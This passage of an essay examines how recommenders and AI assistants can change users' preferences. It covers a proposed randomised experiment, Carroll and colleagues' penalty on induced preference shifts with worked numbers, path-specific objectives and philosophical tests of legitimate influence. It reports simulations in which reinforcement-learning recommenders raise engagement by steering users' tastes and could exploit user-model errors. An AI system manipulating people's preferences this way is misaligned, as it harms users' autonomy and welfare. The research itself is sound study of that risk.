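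People can only resist what they notice, and a missing objection is harder to notice than an answer that is too short. When Jain and colleagues' participants compared political explanations written with and without their history, about half the time they rated the two equally for how well each reflected their views. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, add that profiling is more likely when a system infers traits from behaviour than when people state their preferences. Resistance can also lead to a new mistake. If someone picks long answers only to avoid being pigeonholed, a form of strategic adaptation, the model may wrongly classify them as type B.

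Leaving is the strongest form of resistance, and it can make a bad category look better. Of the 365 people whom the system treats as type A, 320 (88%) really are. If 30 of the 45 mislabelled people get annoyed and leave, the label is right for 96% of those who remain. The category then fits better even though nobody's behaviour or wants have changed.

Resistance probably does stop many wrong categories from lasting, at least where the mistake is obvious and easy to correct. It protects people in the middle less, such as the user who picks short answers 56% of the time, because neither type is badly wrong for them and they have little reason to object. The labels implied by advertisements also worked best on people they already partly fitted. If value learners do create self-fulfilling categories, researchers should look first among these people.

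### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could find out by assigning types at random:

1. Everyone compares the same pairs of short and long answers, using a system that does not adapt to them.
2. The researchers pair up people who made similar choices. For one person in each pair, chosen at random, they set the starting probability of type A to 0.88, and for the other they set it to 0.12.
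3. Everyone uses the personalised chatbot for several weeks, and it goes on learning as usual.
4. The researchers switch the personalisation off. Everyone compares a new set of answers from another source, knowing that their choices will not affect any later service, and does so again a month later.

If the two groups choose differently while using the chatbot but alike once it is off, only their behaviour has changed to fit their assigned types. If they still choose differently with it off, the system has probably changed what they want, and a difference that lasts a month is unlikely to come from familiarity alone. The researchers would have to include people who stopped using the chatbot, because their leaving could otherwise create a difference between the groups. They could also tell half the people in each group which type the system had given them, to see whether knowing the label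 adds to the effect.

The experiment need not be very large. About 450 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in how often participants pick the short answer, assuming half are type A, half are type B, and each makes 20 comparisons at the end. Gauthier and colleagues' study of X had more than five times as many participants in total.

None of the studies of types, labels and profiles described above did this, though some earlier experiments did part of it. Adomavicius and colleagues randomly assigned predicted ratings but measured only immediate opinions, and Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned feeds rather than types. A company with a personalised chatbot could run the whole experiment on its own users, and may have done so without publishing the result.

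## What would a penalty on induced preference change have to measure?

That experiment would show how a system had changed people after several weeks of use. To prevent the change, a company would have to estimate it during training and penalise the system for it. This change, called the induced preference shift, is the difference between the preferences a person has after using a system and those the person would have had under a stated baseline. Both sets of preferences are hard to estimate, because platforms record choices rather than preferences and nobody experiences both the system and the baseline over the same period.

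In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate how people's preferences would change with and without a recommender, and to penalise the difference. They point out that ordinary engagement scores do not measure preference change. A system could change everything a person wants and still score well, provided the person kept clicking.

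### Inferring preferences and how they move

As on the video site, the method represents a person's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and an item as another list, x. Multiplying the two lists as before gives u · x, the item's value to the person. In the researchers' tests, every list, drawn as an arrow, had length 1, so values ranged from −1, for an item the person dislikes as much as possible, to 1, for a perfect match.

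A choice model links these hidden values to what people pick:

chance of picking x ∝ (share of x on the page) × exp(β u · x)

Here β sets how reliably people pick what they like. Suppose a page is half perfect matches and half items worth 0 to the person. The person picks a match 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4.

Preferences also change, and in the simulations of news and political posts described earlier, programmers decided how. Carroll and colleagues instead train a neural network on records of what each page offered and what the person picked. At every step the network estimates the person's current preferences, and the choice model uses this estimate to predict the next pick. Training adjusts the network so that the choice model assigns a higher probability to the actual pick. The network never receives anyone's true preferences, and it learns to estimate them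 only because good estimates predict choices.

### Simulating a recommender that nobody has used

The trained network can then simulate users. To forecast how a new recommender would affect someone, the program starts with that person's history, has the recommender choose a page of items, and picks one at random, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. It adds the page and the pick to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs shows how the person's preferences would probably change.

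The penalty also needs an estimate of how the person's preferences would have developed under a different recommender. For someone who has already used the site for a while, a second network infers their initial preferences from their later choices, and a third uses those initial preferences to make the estimate.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the person's initial preferences, so that any departure from them counts against the system. They call this very crude, because people change anyway and a good system should not prevent that. The other is the preferences the person would have after the same period of random recommendations. Ideally, they would know what someone would come to want if they could see and take in everything on the site. That is impossible, but a random selection at least removes the recommender's choices, though the feed still reflects what the site stocks.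 The later paper about Bob, which Micah Carroll also led, measured influence against inaction instead. Whether any of these baselines is the right standard is partly a moral question.

### Putting a number on the shift

For each item a person picks, the method takes its value under the person's actual preferences and subtracts its value under the baseline preferences. The total over all steps is the "distance" between the two courses:

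distance = Σ (u_actual · x − u_baseline · x)

The penalised objective is engagement minus a weight times each of the two distances. If both weights are one third, the terms rearrange into

⅓ (u_actual · x + u_initial · x + u_random · x)

The system then maximises the sum of three scores: how much the person values the pick now, how much they would have valued it at the start, and how much they would value it after random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues gave the three equal weight.

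Suppose the first entry in each list stands for cookery and the second for football. A viewer starts at (1, 0) and would drift to (0.8, 0.6) under random recommendations. One recommender shows football, (0, 1), until the viewer's preferences are (0, 1) too. Another shows cookery, (1, 0), and the viewer stays at (1, 0).

| | Value now | Value at the start | Value under random recommendations | Sum |
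|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer moved to football, shown football | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Viewer still at cookery, shown cookery | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Engagement alone cannot tell these apart, because both viewers get exactly what they now want. The penalised objective clearly favours leaving the viewer alone.

It does not favour leaving them entirely alone, though. If the viewer drifts to (0.8, 0.6) and gets items that match, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8, the same as for not drifting. The highest sum, about 2.90, is for a viewer who stops halfway, so a system that could control the drift would have a slight incentive to stop it there.

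The formula also gives an awkward result for someone whose preferences have already changed. If the viewer is at (0, 1), showing football scores 1.6, but showing cookery scores 0 + 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The system should therefore show cookery to a person who no longer cares for it, which is a mild form of reward lock-in. This happens because two of the three scores come from preferences the person does not have.

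A heavier penalty can also change what the system is rewarded for, not just how cautious it is. If both weights are a half, the person's present preferences no longer affect the objective. If both are 1, present engagement counts negatively, so the system scores higher when people dislike what they pick.

A large enough gain in engagement can also outweigh the penalty for a shift. If the viewer's new love of football were three times as strong as their old love of cookery, at (0, 3), football would score 3 + 0 + 0.6 = 3.6 and beat the alternatives. Carroll and colleagues' tests excluded this case by giving all preferences the same length. *Constructive Alignment* instead proposes caps, which no gain in engagement can override, on how far preferences may diverge from the baseline at each step and in total.

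Finally, unlike an ordinary distance, this "distance" can be zero when preferences differ greatly. If a viewer who picks cookery is at (0.8, 0.6) and would otherwise have been at (0.8, −0.6), they have come to like football instead of disliking it, but the distance is 0 because the value of cookery is 0.8 in both cases. The penalty captures a change only if it affects the value of what the person picks. The distance can also be negative, when the person would have valued their picks more under the baseline.

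### The simulated test

Carroll and colleagues checked their estimates on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users shifted towards preferences that they expected future pages to satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from an economic theory.

Users' choices were more reliable in some parts of the circle than in others, with β peaking at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. From an even mix of items, a user at 80° would pick items worth about 0.45 on average, and a user at 270° would pick items worth about 0.86. A recommender could therefore gain by moving people to 270°, where they would be more predictable. Under random recommendations, they tended to drift towards 80°, almost the opposite side of the circle.

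The researchers generated 10,000 records of ten steps each, using 7,500 to train the networks and 2,500 to check them. They first tested the penalty under ideal conditions, using the simulated users' true preferences and the true rules for how those preferences changed in both training and scoring. They compared recommenders that count only the next pick with recommenders that use reinforcement learning to plan ahead. The scores below are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The rounded parts do not add up exactly to the published sums, but the differences are slight.

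| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next pick only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next pick only, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement by moving people to a part of the circle where they picked things their baseline selves would have disliked. The penalty largely stopped this, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this fall of about 30% as slight, though few companies would agree. The penalised system got less engagement than the simple recommender that optimised only for the next pick.

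Training rewarded the penalised system for exactly this sum, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that training worked but not that anyone would be better off. Every user was also simulated.

One result suggests that the penalty overshot. On average, users of the penalised system picked items worth more under their initial preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28), so their distance from the initial baseline was −0.93. The same thing happens when the formula recommends cookery to a new football fan.

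A real company would not know its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained the recommenders on simulated choices from their learned networks. They then scored each recommender twice, once with the networks' estimates and once with the truth:

| Trained on the learned networks | Estimated sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 |

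The estimates ranked the two systems correctly, which is a real success given that the networks had never received anyone's preferences. But they were nearly right for the harmless system and far too high for the manipulative one. Most of the error came from the random baseline. The networks estimated that users' picks would be worth 1.48 to their baseline selves, when the true figure was −1.83. This is a weakness in a safety check, which should ideally be most accurate for the systems that change people's preferences most.

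### Why behaviour is not enough

In most of these tests, the researchers gave their method the correct choice model. When they gave it a somewhat wrong one, it still estimated preferences fairly well. The wrong model also predicted held-out choices less accurately, so an engineer could notice the error.

However, a wrong choice model can also predict choices as accurately as the right one. For example, a viewer at (1, 0) with a β of 2 loves cookery and usually picks what they like, while a viewer at (−1, 0) with a β of −2 hates cookery and usually picks what they dislike. β u · x is the same for both, so they pick every item with the same probability, and we couldn't tell them apart from any record of their choices.

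Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants. They describe a person as a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who watches cookery programmes every night may love them and choose well, hate them and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing at all and act from habit. More observations of behaviour would not help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of how the person behaves.

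Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help here. "This person wants nothing and just behaves like this" is about as short as an explanation can be, because it only has to describe the behaviour. A realistic account of someone's wants and weaknesses is longer. Reversing all the wants, along with the planner that turns them into behaviour, gives an account that fits equally well and is almost the same length. Engineers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which they cannot derive from observation alone.

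Some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as the assumption that viewers don't systematically pick what they hate. Milder cases are harder for a penalty to handle. Someone who watches clips until two in the morning may want to watch them, or may want to sleep but find it hard to stop. A recommender that leads them to watch more serves them in the first case and harms them in the second, but the clicks are the same in both.

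*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) gives a more hopeful result. Small biases in behaviour, if chosen adversarially, can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but under reasonable assumptions the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of how people choose. If those assumptions hold for recommenders, research on how people choose would make a penalty more accurate, even if the model never became perfect.

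Strategic adaptation adds another error. Some of the people Cen and colleagues surveyed ignore content they like so that they will not get too much of it, and a choice model would record this as dislike. Comparing the person with a random-feed baseline may make the error worse, because nobody has a reason to steer a random feed. A strategic viewer whose tastes stayed the same would then behave differently under the two recommenders, and the subtraction would show a false induced shift.

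A company could reduce this problem by occasionally asking people to choose from a separate set of items, after promising that the recommender will never use the answers. *Constructive Alignment* treats even asking as an intervention, and reviews research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Asking the same questions of people on the ordinary feed and people on a random feed would help, since much of the effect of asking should cancel out when the two groups are compared.

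The answers would still cover only some of what people want. *Constructive Alignment* separates immediate wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that by "preferences" they mean whatever explains a person's choices at the moment, which leaves out long-term preferences. If someone gave up the ambition to run a restaurant but kept picking the same cookery videos, the penalty would be zero.

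### Records from more than one recommender

Even with the right choice model, a network can learn how people respond only to things they have been shown. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) compares the options people see to treatments in a medical trial. Each person has a potential answer to every possible comparison, but the records contain only their answers to the comparisons they were given. Inferring the rest requires assumptions about how the system assigned the options. If a site has only ever shown football to people it expected to like football, its records provide little evidence of how anyone else would respond to it.

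Carroll and colleagues gave their networks favourable data in this respect. Half of the simulated records came from pages dominated by one kind of content, chosen at random. In the other half, four pages in five were an even mix of all kinds of content, the same as under the random baseline. A company with one personalised recommender would not have such data.

Companies can collect better records if they choose to. For the *KuaiRand* dataset (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the Chinese video app Kuaishou inserted random videos into people's feeds for about two weeks without telling them. Each time the app recommended a list of videos, it had a fixed chance of replacing one with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The published data cover 27,285 people and 1,186,059 showings of random videos, and record twelve kinds of response, such as likes and viewing time.

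That is about 43 random videos per person. The same people each received nearly 12,000 ordinary recommendations over the month the data cover. The records therefore show how people respond to an occasional random video in a personalised feed, which is useful for fitting a choice model. But the baseline requires knowing how tastes would drift if the whole feed were random for weeks, which the records do not show.

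In an experiment described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix divided users at random into eight groups of about a million and showed each group more of one kind of title, such as television series or unscripted programmes, for five weeks. This caused about as much variation as the tests Netflix routinely runs on its recommender, so sustained random variation is practical at scale. The experiment measured how recommendations affect what people choose, but a company could use the same design and check afterwards whether users' tastes had changed.

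The records must also include what each page offered. Luo and colleagues concluded that after the bedtime-reminder campaign, the app probably adjusted its recommendations to people's responses, which increased engagement. A network trained only on what people watched could have misclassified that increase as a new taste.

Many people would also find a completely random feed dull and leave. Those who stayed would not be typical, and the company would have no record of what the others came to want. Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem because their simulated users had to pick something from every page.

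### When training finds the user model's mistakes

Reinforcement learning selects for whatever behaviour scores highest, even if it scores well only because the user model is wrong. A recommender penalised for changing people's preferences could therefore learn to change them in ways the model doesn't detect. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of plans for more independent recommenders, warns that systems can overfit to a simulator's quirks, and that small errors in simulated responses can accumulate into misleading conclusions about people's long-term welfare.

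The circle from the simulation shows how quickly errors could add up. Suppose the network misses a drift of 2° per recommendation. After ten recommendations its error is 20°, and an item it values at 1 is worth 0.94 to the person, which hardly matters. After 45 recommendations the error is 90°, and the same item is worth nothing to them. A ten-step test could easily miss a problem that regular users would encounter within a day.

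Some evidence of this comes from real people, though it concerns chatbots. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. The assistant trained with it scored higher in simulation, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. Another simulated user was a language model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. People preferred the assistant trained with that one 58% of the time.

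Suh and colleagues also found that the assistants trained on role-play scored much lower when paired with the simulator fitted to human messages, a warning sign that is easy to check for. A company could test a penalised recommender in the same way, on a second user model built from different records. This would catch errors in only one of the models, but not a mistaken assumption that both share, such as the choice model.

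Developers already have commercial reasons to build user models. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommender trained on simulated responses from a learned model of users. It had the highest engagement of the systems compared over ten simulated rounds, but those rounds used the same learned model, which the paper calls a useful proxy and not an oracle. Better user models would also help with a penalty, but they wouldn't be enough if they only predicted how people will respond to the recommendations they are going to get. That is what a developer needs to raise engagement, whereas a penalty also depends on what people would have wanted after recommendations they will never get.

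### Removing the incentive instead

A penalty discourages the system from changing people but leaves it with something to gain from doing so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove that incentive. They call parts of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for them and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. The system gets credit only for effects of its actions that do not pass through anything delicate.

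They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing in the short way, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and collects 10. A path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still standing there. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short way.

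On the video site, this means scoring each recommendation by the preferences the viewer would have had under some default. If the default is random recommendations, a football video scores 0.6 and a cookery video 0.8 however the viewer's actual tastes change, so shifting those tastes towards football doesn't raise football's score.

The two methods differ most when something other than the system changes the viewer. Suppose a friend gets the viewer interested in football. A system with a penalty based on initial preferences would gain by reversing the friend's influence, because that would bring the viewer closer to those preferences. A path-specific system that takes the viewer's current preferences as its default at each step would start recommending football and would gain nothing from changing the viewer back.

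Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, in which users become keener on whatever they see. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed each user the same topics more often.

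Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the system's unintended influence is harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove. They also say it could fail if the content that someone finds most interesting, given their current views, is the content that would radicalise them. A system designed only to interest them would then radicalise them as well.

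The method does not avoid the measurement problem either. Suppose good recommendations make a viewer visit more often, and the extra visits change their tastes. The score then depends on a viewer who visits more often because of the recommendations they received, but whose tastes developed as if they had received others. No experiment can produce such a person. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects. Engineers can calculate them in a simulation, but that requires a model of users, with all the assumptions a penalty needs. Freezing preferences at their current values is simpler, and reasonable if people change slowly.

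Someone also has to decide which parts of the world are delicate. In the news simulation, the researchers protected users' preferences but let the system build their loyalty, because they considered it fair to earn loyalty through good service. On a real site, loyalty may be hard to distinguish from a habit people would like to break. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that the right causal diagram for a given system is often unclear.

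That paper also distinguishes removing an incentive from hiding it. One way to hide it is to train a system as if its outputs could not affect certain parts of a person's state. A path-specific objective seems closer to hiding the incentive, since changing people would still increase real clicks. If the company then tried several such systems and kept whichever got the most clicks, it would be selecting for influence again.

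### The nearest test on real users

No published trial appears to have used either method on real people. The closest is an experiment on a large video recommender, reported in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021). The paper's theory assumes that people drift slightly towards recommendations that suit them and away from those that don't. On that assumption, preferences never settle unless someone intervenes, and even a slight liking for one category can lead a system to recommend more and more of it.

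In the experiment, the researchers lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity, which the platform allowed, for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. These users then saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2%. Protecting people from a recommender's influence may therefore involve a much smaller loss than the 30% in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, at least where people are happy to do without the content.

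But the platform had decided in advance which videos were the problem, so it didn't need a choice model, a forecast or a baseline. A general penalty would have to work for tastes that nobody has labelled as good or bad. The researchers also reported only exposure and engagement, so it is unclear whether these users came to want such videos any less.

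## Which changes in preference should a penalty allow?

Even if a video platform could measure exactly how it changed people's preferences, it would still have to decide which changes to penalise, because a lot of influence is welcome. Good teachers get pupils interested in things that used to bore them, and a therapist may help a client stop wanting to drink. A recommender may also change what someone wants by introducing them to jazz. *Constructive Alignment* points out that schools and public health services see changing preferences as part of their job. A penalty on every change would count all of these as harm.

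### When earlier and later selves disagree

In the paper that introduced Bob and the conspiracy theories, Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her original request or what she wants now.

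Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every evaluative state the person could reach. To check for this, we use each state to score every step and list the policies with the highest total. If no policy is on all the lists, the situation is ambiguous. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy according to his original state is never to show him conspiracy theories, while the best according to his changed state is always to show them.

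Bob's scores also describe the tired woman whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise. Many people would favour Bob's original preferences, but the woman's preferences after she has started exercising. A rule that uses only the scores and how actions change them must treat both cases the same way, so by those people's standards it will get one wrong. Better measurement would not help, because the example already gives Bob's scores exactly.

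Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which of a person's states they use for scoring. "Inaction" means the system does nothing.

| Objective | What the system maximises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score from the person as they are at that step | Pays for changing people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | Every step's score from the person as they end up | Ignores all earlier objections, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
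| Initial reward | Every step's score from the person as they started | Causes reward lock-in, or pushes people into lives they come to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step's score from the person as they would have been under inaction | Gives up on improving on the natural course, and can still push people somewhere unwelcome |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's natural course unchanged | Rules out helpful influence, and often everything except inaction |
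| Myopic reward | The next step's score from the person as they are now | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step's score from one state chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose the state, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | The best policies among those that no reachable state scores below inaction | May permit only inaction |

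Natural shifts reward has some appeal as a basis for a penalty, because it lets people change in their own way and gives the system no credit for changing them. But it can also lead the system to push someone into a life he hates, as happens to Derek, the reluctant poet Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit. If the system did nothing, Derek would keep his ambition to be a poet and never act on it. His natural preferences are therefore those of an aspiring poet at every step, so a system that scores by them will push him to become one, even though he scores that life −10 once he is living it.

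The penalised objective from the recommender simulations could lead to the same mistake. It adds up three scores, from the person's present, initial and baseline preferences. Suppose the aspiring Derek scores each step of a poet's life at 10 and each step of his ordinary life at 0, but once he is a poet he scores each step of that life at −10. If the baseline is inaction, each step as a poet totals −10 + 10 + 10 = 10, because the initial and baseline scores both come from preferences he no longer has. Leaving him alone totals 0, so the objective favours making him a poet.

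Using natural preferences also fails to prevent clickbait. The reader in the earlier example would have stayed trusting without clickbait, so the system keeps scoring it at 8, as a trusting reader would. Over ten steps, the system counts 80 points for a reader who got 26.

### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter standard. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every evaluative state the person could reach scores it at least as high as inaction:

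total score of the policy according to θ ≥ total score of inaction according to θ, for every reachable θ

In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. But every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. ParetoUD also forbids the system from choosing a policy if another permitted policy would be better for some state and worse for none.

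In Bob's case, the standard allows only inaction, because every exposure to conspiracy theories lowers the total by 110 on the original Bob's scores. That seems right for Bob, but the same numbers mean that the trainer may never nudge anyone. *Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is very conservative, and suggest that developers should ask whether to build a system at all if it can do nothing unambiguously good.

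The definition also gives a veto to every state the system could produce, including states that only manipulation would produce. If a fitness app could talk someone into hating exercise, the preferences that person would then have could veto the app's ordinary advice. A system that became better at manipulating people could therefore lose permission to help them, even if it never manipulated anyone.

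### Closeness to what would have happened

A penalty could allow changes that would have happened anyway. The best argument for this rule is that nobody at the company has to judge which tastes are good, so a shift towards opera counts the same as an equal shift towards football. The rule also fits what some people say they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

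The main objection is that what would have happened anyway may be bad. Most smokers who want to quit would still be smoking next month, so an app that helped one of them lose the craving would induce a shift. A penalty based only on distance from the baseline could be as large for this app as for one that gave a non-smoker the craving. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. It suggests choosing baselines to suit the context, such as comparing an AI tutor with a human one. This is sensible, but choosing a baseline then requires judging which influence is good, which the test was supposed to avoid.

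### Endorsement before and after

Another option is to ask the people whose preferences change. Asking them beforehand respects their authority over their own lives, but they may not be able to judge a taste they have never had. The trainer's client would refuse, and many people who later came to love opera would have refused too.

Asking afterwards avoids that problem. In a 2019 paper that Carroll and colleagues discuss, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein argue that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges themselves better off. The objection is that influence can make people approve of it, as it does in Bob's case. *Constructive Alignment* includes a test of this kind, called reflective endorsement, which checks whether people, judging by the preferences they end up with, would rather things had gone differently. The changed Bob would pass, so the paper also needs its separate limits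 on how far and how fast a system may change someone.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2022 that people should agree, both before and after a nudge, that it is beneficial. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of this test. Pettigrew's test is less strict than it sounds because it relies on people's overall judgement, which gives some weight to what they value at other times as well as at that moment. The tired woman might not feel like exercising and still agree, on reflection, that her later self's view should count. It is hard to decide how much weight each self should get, and a system that could influence those weights could lead people to approve the changes it makes to their preferences.

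### How the change came about

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. She gives the example of Daniel and Elsa, who both come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something in jazz, so he spends weeks listening to it until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it too. Ammann's test of legitimacy is how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. A strength of this test is that we can use it to condemn what happened to Elsa without implying that anything is wrong with jazz.

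Ammann wants AI systems neither to cause illegitimate changes in preference nor to prevent legitimate ones. A penalty on all induced changes does not account for the second requirement. It would penalise an app for helping Daniel find better records.

Changes can also be suspect when nobody intends them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting what they can't have, without meaning to. A viewer whose page never offers football could lose interest in it this way. Looking for manipulation would miss this, because the site only left football out. But adapting is sometimes wise, as when an injured runner takes up swimming and stops longing for marathons. The viewer's case seems wrong because the limit was unnecessary and the viewer never knew about it.

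Some developers already include tests of process in their training. The principles in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) allow a model to influence people through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. This suits a chatbot better than a recommender, because people mostly acquire a taste for a kind of music by hearing it, not by being given arguments for it. Ammann gives the example of Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm shows Finley many videos about it. Ammann finds this neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

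The other objection is practical. Daniel's induced preference shift could be exactly the same size and direction as Elsa's, so a company would also need records of how the change happened, such as whether the person searched for jazz and whether the videos stopped when they asked. *Constructive Alignment* requires that a system not increase people's factual errors in beliefs that affect their preferences, and this part of the process is easier to check. Its researchers had earlier found that correcting students' mistaken ideas about learning changed the students' preferences about education. A penalty should usually allow a shift of that sort, however large.

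### Wanting to change

Daniel's case also fits the philosopher Agnes Callard's account in *Aspiration* (2018). Aspirants try to come to value something they can't yet fully appreciate, and they only partly understand their reasons until the change is well under way. A penalty can therefore reasonably allow a large change when the person chose its direction, as when someone asks the system for help learning to enjoy opera.

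A request may not amount to informed consent, however. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. People choosing such an experience cannot fully imagine the result or assume that their present values will still be the right ones for judging it. Pettigrew replies that they can reasonably consult the experience of others like them. A recommender with millions of users could supply such evidence, but the evidence would be less useful if the recommender had also influenced how satisfied those users were.

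Paul's problem is less serious when change is gradual and reversible. Someone who finds opera tedious after three evenings can stop going, but a parent can't undo having a child. A bigger limitation is that many good changes begin without any aspiration. Finley had no interest in jazz before the videos appeared, and a system that waited for a request would never have shown them.

### Wants about wants

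In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) considers how recommenders affect people's ability to be themselves. He concentrates on two parts of authenticity. One, taken from Harry Frankfurt, is acting on desires that we want to have. Frankfurt called an ordinary want a first-order desire and a want about our wants a second-order desire. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but deep down wants to be a painter. The other part is self-understanding, because people can't follow their second-order desires without knowing what they are.

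Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they learn mainly from behaviour. Behaviour can't show whether someone who watches a video for twelve seconds likes such videos, regrets watching them or has just stopped scrolling to talk to a spouse.

He also cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set screen time limits that they could not easily override. With no reward for doing so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that many people want to use their phones less than they do, but it is little evidence about which videos they would prefer to want to watch.

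A penalty that measures only first-order wants could make the problem worse. Suppose someone loves celebrity gossip and wishes they didn't. A system that helped them lose interest would be penalised for shifting their preferences, while one that kept serving them gossip might not be.

Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who came to recognise that she was bisexual partly through recommendations. Netflix had been suggesting more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". Brown thinks House learned something about herself from how the systems had grouped her.

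The philosopher Casey Doyle has objected that people who defer to algorithms about their own minds give up the job of making up their minds. Brown replies that House did not defer, because the recommendations led her to ask a question that she then answered herself.

One case can't show how often this happens, or whether House would have reached the same conclusion without the recommendations. But it shows a risk in penalising shifts inferred from choices. People who recognise an attraction they already had may start choosing different series and music, even though their underlying wants haven't changed. If a random feed would not have prompted that recognition, a preference model could misclassify self-discovery as an induced shift and penalise the system for it.

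Self-discovery can also go wrong. Brown imagines Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. In that case, she would have distanced herself from her family because she misunderstood how the algorithm works.

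### Would showing people their categories help?

Brown therefore calls for recommenders that people can control and that explain their recommendations. Control could mean surveys about what people want to see, a choice of outside services to rank their feeds, or a recommender they can talk to. An explanation would have to specify what makes other users "similar", since Farah could not tell from "people like you watched this" whether the system had matched her by behaviour or by address. The Cosmos Institute essay similarly proposes that people should be able to inspect and change their categories, and rely on the changes lasting. Its author found that edits to Twitter's list of interests did not last because the algorithm kept testing new categories.

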